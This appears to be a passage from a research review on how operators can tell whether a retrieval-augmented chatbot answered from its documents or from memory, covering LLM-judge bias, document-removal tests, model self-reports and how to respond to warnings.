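Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested how thirteen models grade answers when their memory contradicts the reference answer they are supposed to apply. The models first graded answers against the original reference. The researchers then replaced it with a false one, either drawn at random from answers of the same type or chosen to be plausible. In one example, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who never played football, or with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. A judge that followed its instructions would then accept the answer that named the replacement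 and reject the one that named Buffon. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Original reference | Random replacement | Original reference, second test | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

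Half of the answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50. The judges' most common error was rejecting answers that obviously matched the false reference. The loss nearly disappeared when the judge itself believed the replacement answer. The loss was larger when the replacement was a famous person and smaller for facts that change quickly. Changing the instructions gave limited help. A stricter prompt cut GPT-4o's loss with random replacements on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2.

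GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of Lee and colleagues' four question sets, which doesn't support their description of the problem as a fundamental limitation of such judges. *Task Matters* warns that the bias may grow in stronger models, because GPT-5.2 had firm answers to the most questions and lost the most accuracy when it had to answer from memory beside a contradicting passage. But that loss means the passage swayed the model, whereas a biased judge overrules the text it is given. GPT-5.2's lower accuracy when told to answer only from an implausible passage is more relevant, but GPT-4o graded the replies and may have marked some wrong for following the passage. In one of the paper's examples, a passage recommends motor oil for toothache, the reply repeats this, and GPT-4o marks the reply wrong because the advice is harmful. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders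 was 0.79 on *Cohen's kappa*, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The human graders' agreement with each other was 0.90.

Recent models thus appear to be better judges than the GPT-4o results suggest, although Lee and colleagues used short reference answers, and documents give a judge much more to misread. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, GPT-5.4 judged the student assistant's replies against the retrieved text. Its average score for support was within 0.04 of the human average, but its kappa with the human raters was only 0.40. The averages could match because the judge overrated support about as much as it underrated it. Such a judge is good enough to compare two versions of a chatbot, but a warning requires an accurate judgment of a single reply.

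Some of this disagreement may come from the human graders. When Thakur and colleagues had models and humans grade the accuracy of 30 answers, the models agreed with the humans somewhat better (0.66) than the humans agreed with each other (0.42). On the simpler task of deciding whether a reply admitted ignorance, denied that the item existed or attempted an answer, the models matched the human majority in 96 percent of 70 cases.

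Judges can also be too lenient. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites Qian and colleagues as finding that citation judges accept claims the cited passage doesn't warrant. Even a judge without any of these faults would check only whether the documents support the answer, so it would pass a remembered answer that happened to agree with them.

### Removing or altering the documents

An operator who rents a closed model can still change its input and ask again. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) runs a version of this test on models that look up facts in an external database. It deletes a fact from the database and asks the question twice, once with search on and once with it off. If the model is right with search off, its weights probably hold the fact. If it is right only with search on, another entry supplied the answer. For example, an airline that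 removed only its refund page could get the old answer from a press release and wrongly conclude that the model had memorized it.

A correct answer without documents shows that the model could have answered from memory, but not that it did. Altering the fact in every document that contains it shows whether the model would follow a change. Each test adds one call per answer, so running both on all 1,000 answers would take 2,000 extra calls and delay every reply. The call without documents takes little compute because its input is short. The call with altered documents takes as much compute as the original, plus the work of writing a convincing alteration.

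Running the tests only on flagged answers takes fewer model calls. In the example with 50 bad answers, the detector raised 230 warnings, so testing them would take 460 extra calls. Suppose the tests confirm 90 percent of the correct warnings and 10 percent of the false ones, and their errors are unrelated to the detector's. That leaves 36 correct and 19 false warnings, so 65 percent of the remaining warnings are right. The assumption about errors is optimistic, because a model that rejects clumsily altered text will look as if it had ignored the original.

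The approach that takes the least computing is to run the tests on a fixed set of typical questions before the system goes live, and to repeat them after each change of model or prompt. This would show how often the model answers from memory on each kind of question, a base rate that the operator also needs to interpret any detector. The set should include questions that the model can't answer from memory. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks* created such questions, and GPT-5's accuracy without documents fell to 1.4 percent on those modeled on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. A correct answer to such a question almost always shows that the model used the documents.

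### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev and colleagues tested this with 155 simple facts and one-sentence documents. In nearly every condition, 92 to 100 percent of runs produced both the expected answer and the expected report of its source. The exception was OLMo-3-7B with irrelevant documents, at 81 to 82 percent, mostly because it sometimes refused to answer.

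These rates only partly measure accuracy, because nobody could verify a report when the document agreed with the model's memory, as it usually does. The model was also instructed to use any relevant document, even one that contradicted its own knowledge, so it could have given every expected report just by detecting whether the document was relevant.

A model's report of where its answer came from can also change when the answer doesn't. After two of the models had answered, Afendulev and colleagues pushed the models' stored vectors along a direction learned from other facts. This reversed 98.9 to 100 percent of the reports, although the answers were already written. The researchers don't claim that such reports are accurate in general, and results from one-sentence documents wouldn't justify that conclusion.

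Timing may matter too. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) used a psychology test in which people tell what they produced themselves from what came from outside. Six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families were almost always right in single trials. After a delay within the conversation, the pattern of errors reversed, and the models did better on outside items than on their own. Telling documents from training is a different task, but the result suggests asking about an answer's source right after the answer.

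Operators can also ask the model for evidence. Cuconasu and colleagues had their models follow each answer with a passage from the documents as proof. With one document, the passage given by the base version of Llama 2 7B contained the model's own answer only 37 percent of the time. Current models should do much better, and a program can check that a quoted sentence appears in the documents. But an accurate quotation can still mislead. Asked who played the Penguin in the television series *Batman*, the chat version of Llama 2 7B answered "Danny DeVito" and quoted a document about the film *Batman Returns*. The same document named the right actor, Burgess Meredith.

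### Two warnings, two responses

When a warning flags an answer as unsupported, the system could withhold the answer, search again, or add a note that the company's documents don't contain this information. Withholding would discard some correct answers, since the models that Joren and colleagues tested were right in 35 to 62 percent of cases in which the documents were insufficient. Cuconasu and colleagues point out that answering from memory isn't wrong in itself, and that an operator who wants the highest accuracy may want to use both sources. A note is enough for a question about the capital of France, but an airline should withhold an unsupported answer about a refund period if it may be liable for that answer. Searching again is also risky, because Thakur and colleagues found that a model given more passages is less likely to say that the answer is missing.

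If an answer came from the model's memory but the documents support it, a warning usually requires no immediate action. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 answers came from memory, and that the documents support 260 of those 300. A detector that always identified the source correctly would raise 300 warnings, of which 40, or 13 percent, would concern answers that need attention now. The other 260 could be useful later, as a list of questions to ask again when the documents change.

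When the airline cuts its refund period from 90 days to 30, the new page no longer supports the remembered "90 days", so a check for support should catch that answer without knowing where it came from. This works only if the judge relies on the new page, not the old rule, which it may have learned from the same public web pages as the chatbot. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, biased judges erred mainly by rejecting answers that matched the changed reference. Such a judge would be more likely to flag the correct "30 days" than to pass "90 days". The airline can test for this before the change takes effect by giving the judge the new page with each of the two replies.
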